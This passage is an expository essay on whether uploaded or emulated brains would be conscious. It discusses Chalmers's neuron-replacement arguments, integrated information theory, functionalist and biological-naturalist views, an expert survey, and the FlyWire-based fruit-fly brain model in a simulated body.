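Searle told a similar story in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) and drew the opposite lesson. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, quotes it at length. Your brain is deteriorating and you are going blind. As a last resort, doctors put silicon chips into your visual cortex, and your sight returns. The deterioration spreads and the doctors keep adding chips, until you have nothing but chips in your head. Searle describes three possible outcomes:

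- Your mental life carries on as before. Searle accepts that this is logically possible but calls it "empirically absurd".
- Your experience shrinks to nothing while your behaviour stays normal. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." You have no control over it.
- Your mental life stays intact, but you gradually lose the ability to act on it. You end up paralysed, and to your horror the doctors give you up for dead.

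Searle used the three outcomes to argue that the brain's power to cause a mind is separate from its power to cause behaviour, so chips might duplicate one without the other. Chalmers sets aside the paralysed patient, because chips that paralyse someone have not copied the brain's organisation, but he takes the blind patient more seriously.

Unlike Joe, the blind patient is right about what he is experiencing. But Chalmers asks what in the patient's head could be having these thoughts. The patient is amazed and wants to scream, yet his remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done if he could see, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. His thoughts have gone from "Nice basketball game" to "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" without any change in the processing. This seems a very good objection, especially to Searle, who held that brains cause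 minds, because the same neurons firing in the same way would have to cause contentment in one case and panic in the other.

Dennett objects instead that Searle assumes nobody is behind the voice that says it sees red. The chips might have produced a second consciousness, with your name and memories, that does see red. You would then be dying while someone else took over your body, and neither you nor the doctors could tell whether this was happening. So an uploading company could be right that its machine was conscious even though the customer had died.

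Searle did not rule this out, but the second mind does not make the first any easier to explain. If the neurons and chips together support the person calmly describing a red object, it is still unclear what supports the person listening in horror.

### Two circuits and a switch

Even if Joe convinces us that the robot has experiences, they might be different from ours. The robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red. Someone halfway along the row might see purple, and would be right to say that the colour was vivid and different from yellow. Chalmers therefore needs another argument to show that the experiences are the same.

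He again imagines a row of systems, this time from a man who sees red to a functional isomorph who sees blue, and compares them at every 10% of replacement. At least one of the ten steps must cover a tenth or more of the difference between seeing red and seeing blue, which he thinks is enough for anyone to notice. The two systems on either side of that step differ physically only in a tenth of the brain at most, where one has neurons and the other has chips. For simplicity, suppose that one sees red and the other blue.

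Surgeons now give the man who sees red a spare silicon circuit that does the same job as the neurons in that tenth of his brain. Both circuits receive the same signals, and a switch determines which one affects the rest of his brain. When the surgeons flip the switch while he is looking at an apple, he becomes like the system that sees blue in every way that matters, so the apple should look blue to him. When they flip it back, the apple should look red again. If they keep flipping the switch, the colour he sees should dance between red and blue.

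He is staring at the apple, but he notices nothing and finishes his sentence about its lovely red, because the rest of his brain gets the same signals from either circuit. Chalmers thinks it is extremely implausible that a rational, attentive person could miss such a change, so Chalmers concludes that the colour does not change, and that neurons and chips with the same function produce the same experience.

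Chalmers's argument has some gaps. Each of the ten steps might change the experience too slightly for anyone to notice, as from dark red to a slightly darker red. The experiences might also differ only at the edge of the visual field, where the man isn't paying attention. The surgeons can't replace too much at once either, because switching half the brain might create a new person with no earlier colour to compare. A machine that thinks much faster than a brain can't share circuits with one, so Chalmers can apply the test only to a slowed-down version. He has no reason to think that speed alone would change colours, but many people who want to upload hope to think faster.

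van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let's Dance!*, accuse the argument of equivocation, which means using a word in two senses. "Change" is a word to be careful with here. The man's experience changes, but he has no experience of its changing, and the story seems absurd partly because we imagine watching the apple turn blue.

Chalmers also argues that if such unnoticed changes are possible, our own experiences might be switching back and forth now, since the molecules in our neurons are always changing. He thinks the only principled way to rule this out is to tie experience to functional organisation. But Block's suggestion about electrochemical signalling offers another way, because that mechanism stays the same when one potassium ion replaces another but changes when a wire replaces a synapse.

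In 1995, Chalmers considered the dancing colours a more powerful argument than Joe. According to Mogensen, he has since changed his mind.

Chalmers says that someone could in principle install the switch in Chalmers's own head, and that he already knows he would report a constant red. He thinks this would be evidence that is hard to dispute. It would be very weak evidence, because the surgeons chose a circuit that guarantees the same report whether or not the colour changes.

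### What organizational invariance promises

Chalmers concludes from both arguments that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same kind. He calls this the principle of organizational invariance. To describe a system's organisation, one lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside input. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system can do and is disposed to do. For a brain, Chalmers expects a description at the level of neurons to be detailed enough. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since a person who is asleep doesn't share the experiences of a twin who is awake.

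If the principle is true, an upload that meets this standard would have the same experiences the original person would have had, as long as the robot's sensors sent the emulated brain the right signals. For example, coffee would taste the same to the upload as it would have to the original person.

Chalmers extends the argument to the people of China and to the Chinese room. Tiny people could replace the neurons one by one. Each person could then do the work of two neurons, then four, keeping written records of the state of each, until a single person with an enormous pile of notes was doing everything. He thinks the system would still have the original experiences, although the person doing the work would not share them.

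Anyone uploading to an ordinary computer depends on this extension, because a processor also simulates many neurons in turn and stores the results. The extension is less convincing than replacing neurons with chips, because the notes, like the water in Searle's pipes, do not act on one another directly.

Chalmers claims only to have shown that the alternatives are implausible, and he says proof is generally not available on such questions. His opponents can still accept that someone like Joe could exist, but he hopes they will see this as a serious drawback of their view.

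### Could Joe be that wrong?

The strength of Chalmers's argument depends on how accurately people judge their own experiences. He assumes that a conscious being who is rational and not distracted can generally judge its own experiences correctly, and he presents this as something we have learned from observation.

All the people we have observed had brains made of neurons. If experience depended on the neurons, we should expect Joe to be wrong, since the chips send the rest of his brain the same signals that normally accompany seeing bright red. Suppose your car's fuel gauge has been accurate for ten years, and then a mechanic disconnects it from the tank and wires it to a battery that keeps the needle on "full". Its past accuracy is no longer a reason to trust it. Joe's past accuracy might likewise be no reason to trust his judgements after the surgery.

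Chalmers could answer that Joe, unlike a gauge, is a thinking person who is having the experiences he misdescribes. That does make the mistake more disturbing. But on Chalmers's own view, experiences do not cause what people say about them, so a law of nature keeps our words and experiences in agreement. If the law connects experience with organisation, they will agree in any isomorph, but if it connects experience with neurons, they may agree only in brains like ours. The law about organisation is neater, which is some reason to prefer it, though not an overwhelming one.

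Chalmers also says that Joe has no "functional pathology", because his brain functions just as the original did. According to Mogensen, Block disagreed in a 2023 book, arguing that the processes Joe uses to examine his experience are malfunctioning completely. Block replies that Chalmers defines health by functional organisation, which assumes the point in dispute. Mogensen thinks the objection is fair, but he still finds Joe's situation bizarre and would not be surprised if somebody repaired Chalmers's argument.

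Some real patients are badly wrong about their own experience. People with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that such people have an impaired ability to form beliefs and "might believe that they are Napoleon". Joe, by contrast, has no trouble finding his seat and is thoughtful and sensible.

The reply distinguishes Joe from these patients, but it doesn't rule out someone like him. Doctors discover Anton syndrome because patients' claims don't match what they can do. If someone's experience faded while all their abilities remained, no doctor could tell. We therefore can't infer much from the lack of any recorded case like Joe's.

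Some theories of consciousness also suggest that healthy people can have experiences without forming judgements about them. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, and this activity might never reach the areas used for judgement and report. Block accepts a similar theory, which gives him a reason unrelated to silicon to doubt Chalmers's assumption. Lamme's theory makes Joe's case somewhat more plausible but doesn't predict it, because being unaware of an experience is different from being convinced that a faint pink is bright red.

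### A statue that turns to gold

Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks defenders of the biological view can keep Chalmers's assumption about judgement and still avoid a case like Joe's. If someone replaced a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time, at some stage it would be unclear whether there was still a bronze of Aristotle, but there would never be a bronze of Plato.

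Mogensen suggests that the same could happen to experience. Suppose that seeing the basketball game is a particular pattern of brain activity. As the surgeons add chips, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is *brain* activity. Halfway along the row, there is no definite answer to whether Joe is having the original vivid experience, but he is definitely not having any other. So he never sees faint pink and mistakes it for something more vivid.

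This only works if experience behaves as a whole. If the surgeons replaced only the neurons that handle vision, one would expect Joe to still hear the crowd and smell the food but see nothing. He would be rational and conscious, yet would not have noticed that he was blind. To avoid this, Mogensen proposes that part of a person's brain activity is conscious only because it belongs to a conscious overall pattern. If it is unclear whether the overall pattern still counts as brain activity, it is also unclear whether Joe hears anything.

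This assumption is controversial, but it is awkward for Chalmers to reject, because he and the philosopher Tim Bayne have defended a similar one, with some reservations. Someone else might reject it because they agree with Lamme that local activity is enough for experience. But Lamme's theory casts doubt on whether people can always judge their experiences accurately, and Chalmers's argument also depends on their being able to.

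Mogensen also has an answer for people who think there must be a sharp boundary. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Perhaps Joe's experience weakens in the way the writing does, so that he would go on seeing bright red until, at some small further step, he saw nothing.

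The proposal about the statue is the better of the two, but it conflicts with the view, held by both Chalmers and Searle, that a being is either conscious or not. Mogensen replies that consciousness evolved gradually, so a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life would be hard to believe, and that nearly every mainstream theory ties consciousness to something vague. He doesn't argue that silicon brains lack experience, but he shows that people who think so need not believe in someone who sees pink and says "bright red", which was supposed to be the main reason for giving up their view.

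### What a chip would have to copy

Every version of the story assumes that a chip can do a neuron's job. If no chip could, perhaps because no computer can calculate what a neuron does, Chalmers says his principle would be unaffected, because it concerns only functional isomorphs and none could be made of silicon. The principle would then be no help to anyone who wants to be uploaded.

Mogensen raises a similar possibility, citing the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao. Under the laws of nature, a functional isomorph of a conscious brain might have to be built from neurons, glial cells and the like. Organizational invariance could then be true without implying that any upload is conscious, because an upload made of other materials would not be a functional isomorph.

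A chip would have to reproduce how a neuron strengthens some of its synapses and weakens others, and how it responds to hormones, fever and drugs. If Joe drinks three beers at the game, the alcohol affects his remaining neurons, but it affects the chips only if they measure it and work out what it would have done to the cells they replaced. Otherwise, the alcohol would affect only part of Joe's brain. He would then behave differently from the original man, and Chalmers's argument would no longer apply to him.

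Chips might still be able to replace neurons. Engineers could build in each influence as they discovered it, and Chalmers's standard would let them leave out anything that never affects behaviour. But they might then leave out something that defenders of the biological view think matters, such as the electrochemical mechanism that Block suggests.

In *Mind uploading: a philosophical counter-analysis* (2014), Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher of science at the City University of New York, replied to Chalmers's essay on uploading, which appeared in the same book. IEET describes Pigliucci as much more pessimistic than Chalmers and unconvinced that uploads would be conscious. According to IEET, Chalmers sees no reason for such doubts unless biological material has some magical power to produce consciousness.

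Pessimists need not believe in magic to think, as Searle did, that a model of a brain no more feels than a model of a stomach digests. But the comparison is limited, because a patient who could not digest food would soon become ill, while a patient whose experience had faded would seem well. Anyone who thinks neurons supply something their replacements lack still has to explain what Joe's life is like once he has lost some of it.

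In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) reject the idea that what a brain is made of makes no difference to consciousness, calling it "a debatable metaphysical hypothesis, not a scientific fact". Under their view, Biological Idealism, experience is a fundamental part of reality, only a living body that maintains itself can be a conscious subject, and an AI can be at best a "functional mimic".

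No experiment has established organizational invariance, but Chalmers's argument does not assume it. He starts by supposing that silicon does prevent experience, then tries to show that this leads to a conclusion too implausible to believe.

Joe is also a difficult case for Biological Idealism. He eats, breathes and heals when he cuts himself, so he is alive, although half his brain is silicon. If only his body has to be alive, he might stay conscious even after the surgeons had replaced every neuron, while the same silicon brain in a metal robot would feel nothing. If his brain cells have to be alive too, Bekkers and Ciaunica, like Searle, have to explain what happens to his experience as the surgeons remove them.

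### A copy built overnight

Most plans for uploading involve scanning a brain and building the copy all at once. Chalmers's argument applies to these copies too, because it only requires that each system in the series from neurons to chips be possible, even if no brain is ever gradually replaced. If the silicon brain at the end of the series is conscious, an identical one built all at once should be too, unless its history makes a difference.

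Chalmers admits that the experiment with the switch cannot rule out that experience depends partly on a person's past, because switching to a spare circuit does not change that past. For example, a man born in the southern hemisphere might see green where his exact physical twin, born in the north, sees red. But his birthplace would have to affect what he sees now without leaving any trace in his brain, and Chalmers reasonably thinks this unlikely.

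Gradual replacement may still matter for survival, because Kurzweil's overnight copy might see red just as he does and still be someone else. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends the view that a person could survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue against preferring gradual replacement.

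Gradual replacement also has a practical advantage over a scan, which has to capture everything at once. If a chip is faulty, the patient may start to slur her words or forget names, and the surgeons can correct it before they go on.

Chalmers expects that once people have partly uploaded friends and relatives, who have silicon in their heads but behave as they always did, few will seriously think that these people have lost consciousness. Kurzweil similarly predicts that people will believe machines that claim to be conscious. Both predictions may well come true without showing that the partly uploaded people or the machines are conscious.

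## The same brain emulation on an ordinary computer and on brain-like chips

Suppose engineers install Anna's emulation in two robots that differ only in their chips. One has an ordinary processor. The other has brain-like, or neuromorphic, chips with a separate circuit for each of Anna's neurons and a wire for each connection between them. Both robots pull back from the hot coffee at the same moment and complain in the same words. Anyone who thinks the right computation is enough for experience should reach the same verdict on both, but integrated information theory, one of the best-known scientific theories of consciousness, implies different verdicts.

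### One neuron in two machines

One of Anna's neurons might receive signals from two others at once, through synapses with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5. It fires if the total reaches 1. In the processor robot, the strengths are numbers in memory. The processor fetches them, adds them, compares 1.1 with 1 and records in memory that the neuron has fired. It then uses the same adding circuit for each of the other neurons in turn before starting the next time step.

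In the brain-like robot, two pulses arrive along two wires and add charge to a component that stores it. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the circuit sends its own pulse to the circuits downstream. All the circuits run at the same time, and each performs only its own function.

A chip can be called neuromorphic without closely following the brain's wiring. IBM's TrueNorth chip, for example, uses a single circuit in each core to update 256 neurons in turn. The brain-like robot in this story needs hardware that follows the brain's wiring more literally.

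Chandaria and other researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind, sort theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as critical. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) lists five levels: behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the organisation of a living body, and the body's relation to its environment. Anna's robots match in behaviour and computation, and neither has a living body. They differ in internal causal structure, so the choice of hardware matters most to theories that treat that level as critical.

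The choice of chip could also matter to a functionalist. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that someone can believe consciousness is a matter of computation and still deny that digital machines are conscious, because the brain's computation might be essentially analog. Such a person might think the robot with brain-like chips is more likely to be conscious, since its circuits hold continuously varying voltages. Someone can also reject computational functionalism and still accept that a digital machine could be conscious if its hardware has the right architecture.

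### What integrated information theory measures

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT) by starting from experience, whereas most theories of consciousness start from the brain and look for the activity that goes with experience. He lists features that every experience seems to have and asks what a physical system would need to have them. An experience exists for the person who has it, so the system must affect itself and not just its surroundings. An experience is also unified, since nobody sees the two halves of a room as two separate experiences. The system must therefore work as a whole, in a way its parts could not match if they were independent.

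Tononi measures this with a quantity called φ (phi). For example, suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. If switch A is now on and switch B is off, then a moment ago A was off and B was on, and the same will be true a moment from now. Of the four possible arrangements, only one could have led to the present one, and only one can follow it. If the wire from A to B is cut and B receives random noise instead, B's next position is random, so more than one arrangement can follow. Replacing the other wire with noise would make A's next position random in the same way.

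To find φ for a system, one considers every way of cutting it into parts and picks the cut that does the least damage, adjusting for the number of connections each cut breaks. φ measures how much of the system's power to specify its own causes and effects that cut removes. If any cut does no damage, φ is zero. Suppose B still copies A, but A takes its position from outside and ignores B. Cutting B's influence on A changes nothing because there was none, so the pair has a φ of zero and the theory does not count it as one thing.

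The calculation has to cover every possible set of parts because, according to the theory, when sets overlap, only the one with the highest φ is conscious. That set is called a complex. The full pattern of causes and effects within the complex is supposed to be what the experience is like. Albantakis (2025) gives the example of space in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*. She and other supporters of IIT think a visual scene feels spread out because neurons connected in a grid have causes and effects that overlap and include one another, as regions of space do.

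Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch explain in *Consciousness* (2014) why the program plays no part in this. They regard consciousness as an intrinsic property of a physical system, like mass. A simulation of a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer, and for the same reason they would not expect a simulated brain to be conscious. The computer itself has its own causes and effects, so they would examine its transistors to see which of them form a complex. They expected the computer to break down into many tiny complexes, because each component in a digital circuit connects directly to only a few others.

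The comparison with a star has the same weakness as the comparison with a rainstorm, since it only helps if consciousness is like mass. But IIT doesn't depend on this comparison. Its reason for treating consciousness as physical is that an experience exists for its subject whether or not anybody interprets the system as running a program.

### Four gates and a computer of 117

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Tononi, Koch and Albantakis, tested this reasoning on systems small enough to analyse. They took PQRS, a system of four logic gates, and a simple computer that could simulate it. A logic gate is a component that switches on or off according to its inputs.

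*Only what exists can cause* (2022), an essay on free will in IIT, summarises the result. The computer has 117 gates and, with the right program, does whatever PQRS does, so the two are functionally equivalent. PQRS is a single complex, and its four gates support a rich structure of causes and effects. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero. A few of its parts, such as the memory registers and the clock, have some integrated information, but their causes and effects are trivial and unrelated to PQRS. They would be the same if the computer were simulating some other system.

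The essay describes the computer as an aggregate of "dust" and adds that the conclusion does not depend on the size of the computer or of the system it simulates. Findlay and colleagues likewise conclude that, on this theory, a digital computer could imitate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experiences.

According to IIT, then, Anna's processor robot would have no experience of the coffee. If its registers had any experience, it would be minimal and the same whether the machine was running Anna's emulation or a spreadsheet.

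The brain-like robot is more like PQRS than like the computer, since its circuits act on one another as Anna's neurons did. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), IIT does not require biology, and a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Koch similarly said in a talk, *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, that human-level consciousness would need neuromorphic hardware. But these claims establish only that the brain-like robot could be conscious under IIT. Nobody has calculated φ for a machine of that size, and *Only what exists can cause* explicitly leaves fully neuromorphic computers out of its discussion.

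Chalmers's story of Joe raises a difficulty for IIT. Engineers could move Anna's emulation from the chips to the processor a few neurons at a time. If IIT is right, her experience should shrink or break up along the way, while she goes on describing the taste of the coffee exactly as before. The roboticist Murray Shanahan used variations on the neuron-replacement story against the theory in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Supporters of IIT can accept the result, because they already hold that systems that behave the same way can differ in what they experience. But they then have to accept that there could be somebody like Joe, which Chalmers thought a serious drawback.

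### How well the theory has done

IIT explains why the cerebellum seems to contribute nothing to experience, even though it has more neurons than the cortex. Albantakis attributes this to the cerebellum's layout, which consists largely of separate modules whose signals run mostly in one direction. IIT also explains why we lose consciousness in deep sleep, when neurons in the cortex stay active but stop influencing one another in the usual way.

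Calculating φ in full is infeasible for anything as big as a brain. Four on-off gates have 16 possible states, while 117 gates have about 10<sup>35</sup>, and the number of sets of gates and ways to divide them also grows exponentially. Researchers usually work with three to six units and apply what they learn to larger networks, or they measure something in the brain that they expect to rise and fall with φ.

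The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that, under the theory, a big enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted this. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience, though many neuroscientists take it seriously.

The unfolding argument is one argument that IIT is untestable. For any limited stretch of time, engineers can replace a network that has loops with a longer, loop-free one that gives the same responses. According to IIT, the loop-free network has a φ of zero. An experimenter who relies on what subjects say and do would get the same data from both networks, so no such experiment could support IIT's claim that they differ in consciousness. Albantakis replies that this ignores first-person experience. Each of us can confirm that our reports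 match what we feel, but the loop-free network would have no experience to check its reports against. Her reply defends the use of human reports as evidence, but it gives an outsider no way to check IIT's conclusion about Anna's robots.

In 2025 *Nature* published the Cogitate Consortium's direct test of IIT against global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to broadcasting. Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers had agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with functional MRI, magnetic-field sensors and, in some patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

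IIT's supporters predicted that the back of the cortex would carry information about the picture for as long as it was visible, and that areas there would stay synchronised throughout. The workspace theorists predicted that the front of the brain would carry the information, with a burst of activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished.

Each theory got something right and something important wrong. Some areas at the back of the brain responded for as long as the picture lasted, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation among them. The front of the brain carried information about what kind of thing people were looking at, but little about some other features, such as which way it was facing, and it generally showed no burst of activity when the picture vanished.

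Nobody in the experiment calculated φ or tested a computer, so the results bear only indirectly on either robot. Albantakis says the dispute over machines will depend on how well each theory explains human consciousness, and the missing synchronisation was a failure of integrated information theory on that point. Global workspace theory did no better. It might imply the same answer for Anna's two robots, since both broadcast the same information, but Albantakis notes that its supporters have never settled whether a workspace is enough for consciousness in anything other than a healthy adult human.

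### When is a simulation the real thing?

Functionalists can agree with IIT that behaviour is not enough for consciousness and still think the robot running on an ordinary computer might be conscious. Kanai and Ma (2026) try to specify what a simulation would need to be conscious in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*.

They separate three relations between a machine and what it models. A machine simulates a storm if we interpret its numbers as temperatures and wind speeds. It implements a computation if its physical states also follow the computation's rules for every possible input, including inputs it never receives. It realises the computation if those states are also real causal divisions in the machine, not groupings an observer has chosen. In their view, only realisation counts. This requirement is meant to answer Searle's objection that computation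 depends on an interpreter.

Their example is close to the pair of switches. One unit, *x*, copies the other, *y*, while *y* copies *x* and reverses it if an input signal is on:

*x*<sub>next</sub> = *y*, and *y*<sub>next</sub> = *x* ⊕ *u*,

where *u* is the input and ⊕ means that the result is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. An outsider sees only *x*. If *x* starts at 0, *y* starts at 1 and the input stays off, the two swap values for ever and the outsider sees 0, 1, 0, 1.

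Engineers could build this with two registers (small memory units) that keep overwriting each other. They could also use a long chain of components with no loops, with one pair for each moment, or a table that stores the right output for every sequence of inputs. All three designs would give the same outputs over the period they were built for.

Kanai and Ma distinguish these systems by intervening on their internal parts. If someone holds the *y* register at 0, *x* soon settles at 0 and stays there. In the loop-free chain, no single part plays the role of *y*, so one would have to hold a whole series of parts to get the same effect. The table may have no part that one could hold in this way. Only the two registers realise the original organisation, so the unfolding argument does not work against a functionalist who cares about internal mechanisms.

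An engineer could try something similar with Anna's processor robot by changing the stored voltage of one model neuron. The model neurons downstream would respond as the cells in Anna's brain would have done, which is a point in the robot's favour. But an ordinary computer may move the stored voltage to a different part of its memory while the program is running, so no physical part has to play that neuron's role for long. Only an item in the program persists, and it is debatable whether such an item is a real division in the machine. Kanai and Ma say that whether an ordinary computer passes their test depends on how its hardware and software are organised.

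Kanai and Ma disagree with IIT mainly about the scale at which to look for consciousness. IIT's supporters start from a computer's hardware and find only many tiny, separate systems. Kanai and Ma object that an outside observer has chosen hardware elements as the units, and that combinations of those elements might better reveal the system's own organisation. IIT does allow several small parts to count as one larger unit, but it also says that only the scale with the highest φ can be conscious. Kanai and Ma leave open the possibility that one system has experiences at several scales. Anna's emulation could then be conscious at the level of model neurons, whatever was happening at the level of transistors.

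This is a fair challenge, since IIT's conclusion about the processor robot depends heavily on that rule. But a brain also has organisation at several scales. Without some rule for choosing among them, Anna's head might have contained more than one subject even when her brain was still made of neurons. Kanai and Ma admit that they have no principle for picking the right scale.

Their main theorem is that if consciousness depends on intrinsic organisation, two systems with the same intrinsic organisation will be alike in consciousness. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. Their paper defines Chalmers's organizational invariance more exactly, but people who doubt that organisation is enough for consciousness can accept the theorem without changing their minds.

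### Seth on life and Jaeger on models

Anil Seth's 2025 article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* gives reasons to doubt that either robot would be conscious. Seth thinks the brain constantly predicts the causes of the signals it receives. Many of those signals come from inside the body, and the predictions help keep conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the limits we need to survive. On his account, emotions and moods are how this regulation feels. Even individual cells must continually rebuild themselves to stay alive. Seth therefore suspects that experience depends on life, though he does not claim to have proved it.

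He also doubts that we can separate what a brain does from what it is made of as neatly as we separate software from hardware. For example, neurons may sometimes fire to deal with the by-products of their own metabolism. A replacement neuron that copied this firing would have no need for it unless engineers also gave it a metabolism.

Both of Anna's robots run on batteries. Her emulation can include a model of blood sugar, and the robot will act hungry when the simulated level falls, but nothing in the machine will starve. A robot that had to keep its own battery charged would have a real need. Seth could reply that a robot can be restarted after its battery runs flat, while a cell that stops maintaining itself falls apart.

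Kanai and Ma answer that if metabolism or self-maintenance is essential to consciousness, a copy has to reproduce it, and an ordinary emulation fails. But they ask what the living material contributes, since another material might be able to play the same causal role, as with Block's synapses.

Seth has more of an answer to this than Searle did, because he connects regulation of the body with particular feelings, such as hunger and fear. The connection is harder to see for experiences that seem to have little to do with survival, such as the blue of a distant hill. Perhaps brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and consciousness came from the kind of processing this required. A machine could then have the same processing without the purpose, as Anna's emulation would. Every conscious being we know of is alive, but that fits both explanations.

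The biologist Johannes Jaeger made a simpler objection in 2026, that uploading confuses a model with the thing it models. This is plainly right about a stored connectome or a recording of every neuron's activity, neither of which would respond if someone spoke to it.

A running emulation is harder to dismiss in this way because some properties do carry over into a model, as Chalmers said in reply to the rainstorm comparison. Kanai and Ma argue that calling something a simulation does not establish which properties it lacks, so a critic has to name a missing feature and explain why consciousness needs it. IIT's supporters name the hardware's causal structure, and Seth names metabolism. Jaeger's charge needs support from a claim like theirs, though it is a fair reminder that engineers who judge a copy by its behaviour may leave out something that experience requires.

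### What 67 respondents thought

Most people who study the question closely seem to expect that some computer could be conscious. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 people in February and March 2025 how likely it was that "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, are possible in principle. The median answer was 90%, the mean was 86.4%, and the most common answer was 100%. Respondents rated brain simulations as the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle.

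The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad found many of them through groups that work on digital minds or AI safety, and they warn that the sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. Philosophers in general may be less convinced. In the PhilPapers survey, they were divided over whether future AI systems will be conscious, though that question was not about what is possible in principle.

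People gave mostly familiar reasons. Supporters cited the argument from gradually replacing neurons and the lack of evidence that biology is necessary. Doubters thought that computational functionalism was probably false, or that experience might need a living substrate. One comment was that "possible" could mean either free of contradiction or allowed by the laws of nature. Someone using the first meaning could have answered 100% while expecting that no actual computer would feel anything.

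The question also covered any kind of computer, so a supporter of IIT could have given a very high figure with brain-like chips in mind and still have refused to be uploaded to an ordinary processor.

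## A fruit fly's brain model in a simulated body

Nobody has run a human emulation on either kind of hardware. The nearest thing to an uploaded animal so far is a model of a fruit fly's brain, which the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected to a simulated fly body in March 2026. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly," but several neuroscientists who work on flies replied that it had not.

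### From brain slices to a running model

The wiring came from one adult female fly. Researchers preserved her brain, cut it into very thin sections and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software traced each neuron from one section to the next, and people corrected its mistakes. Software also predicted where the synapses are and which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, according to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. The FlyWire Consortium published the resulting map in October 2024. It covers 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections, according to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an essay about Eon's announcement.

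Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a version of this map with 127,400 neurons into a model that runs. They used "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, which are about the simplest model neurons that biologists consider plausible. Each one has a voltage *v* that rests at −52 millivolts and changes according to

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52)) / 20,

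where *t* is the time in milliseconds and *g* is the input from other neurons. The input fades quickly, at the rate d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/5. When an upstream neuron fires, *g* rises by 0.275 for each synapse between the two neurons, or falls by that amount if the upstream neuron is inhibitory. If *v* reaches −45, the neuron fires, goes back to −52 and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds. Without input, the voltage leaks back to its resting level, which explains the name. On these figures, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire, or fewer if they act repeatedly in quick succession.

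Shiu and colleagues took almost all these values from earlier studies. They adjusted only the 0.275, which applies to every synapse in the brain, so they had little room to tune the model to give the answers they wanted.

### Sugar, dust and 95% accuracy

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest part of the proboscis. MN9 responded strongly in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it did so in only one run out of 100, so the response depended on the fly's own wiring.

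They also tested the model's predictions on living flies, using light to switch particular neurons on or off. Earlier research had linked one group of taste neurons with attraction to salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding. The neurons did discourage feeding in living flies, except when the sugar was very strong, and the model had predicted that exception too.

The model also did well on grooming. When something touches a fly's antennae, sensory neurons there set off a circuit that makes the fly clean its antennae with its front legs. The model predicted that one group of these sensory neurons would barely activate a key neuron in the circuit, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. The group has 78 synapses onto that neuron, so anyone who looked only for strong connections on the map would probably have guessed wrong.

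Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions the researchers could check were correct. Eon's announcement, which Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reprints, gives the model's accuracy as 95%. That figure matches one part of the study, in which the researchers activated 106 types of neuron and checked whether the proboscis moved. The model was right about 101. But only 14 types produced movement, so always predicting "no movement" would have been right 87% of the time. The model was right on 84% of the remaining predictions, which is still impressive with only one adjustable number.

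### What moved the fly's legs

In Eon's video, a fly walks across virtual sand towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing academic model with 87 joints that its makers based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the system repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

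1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Virtual dust, for example, activates the touch neurons of the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through the connectome.
3. The software reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which in a living fly carry signals from the brain towards the body, and converts it into commands such as "go forward" or "turn".
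4. The body carries out the commands, and this changes what the fly senses.

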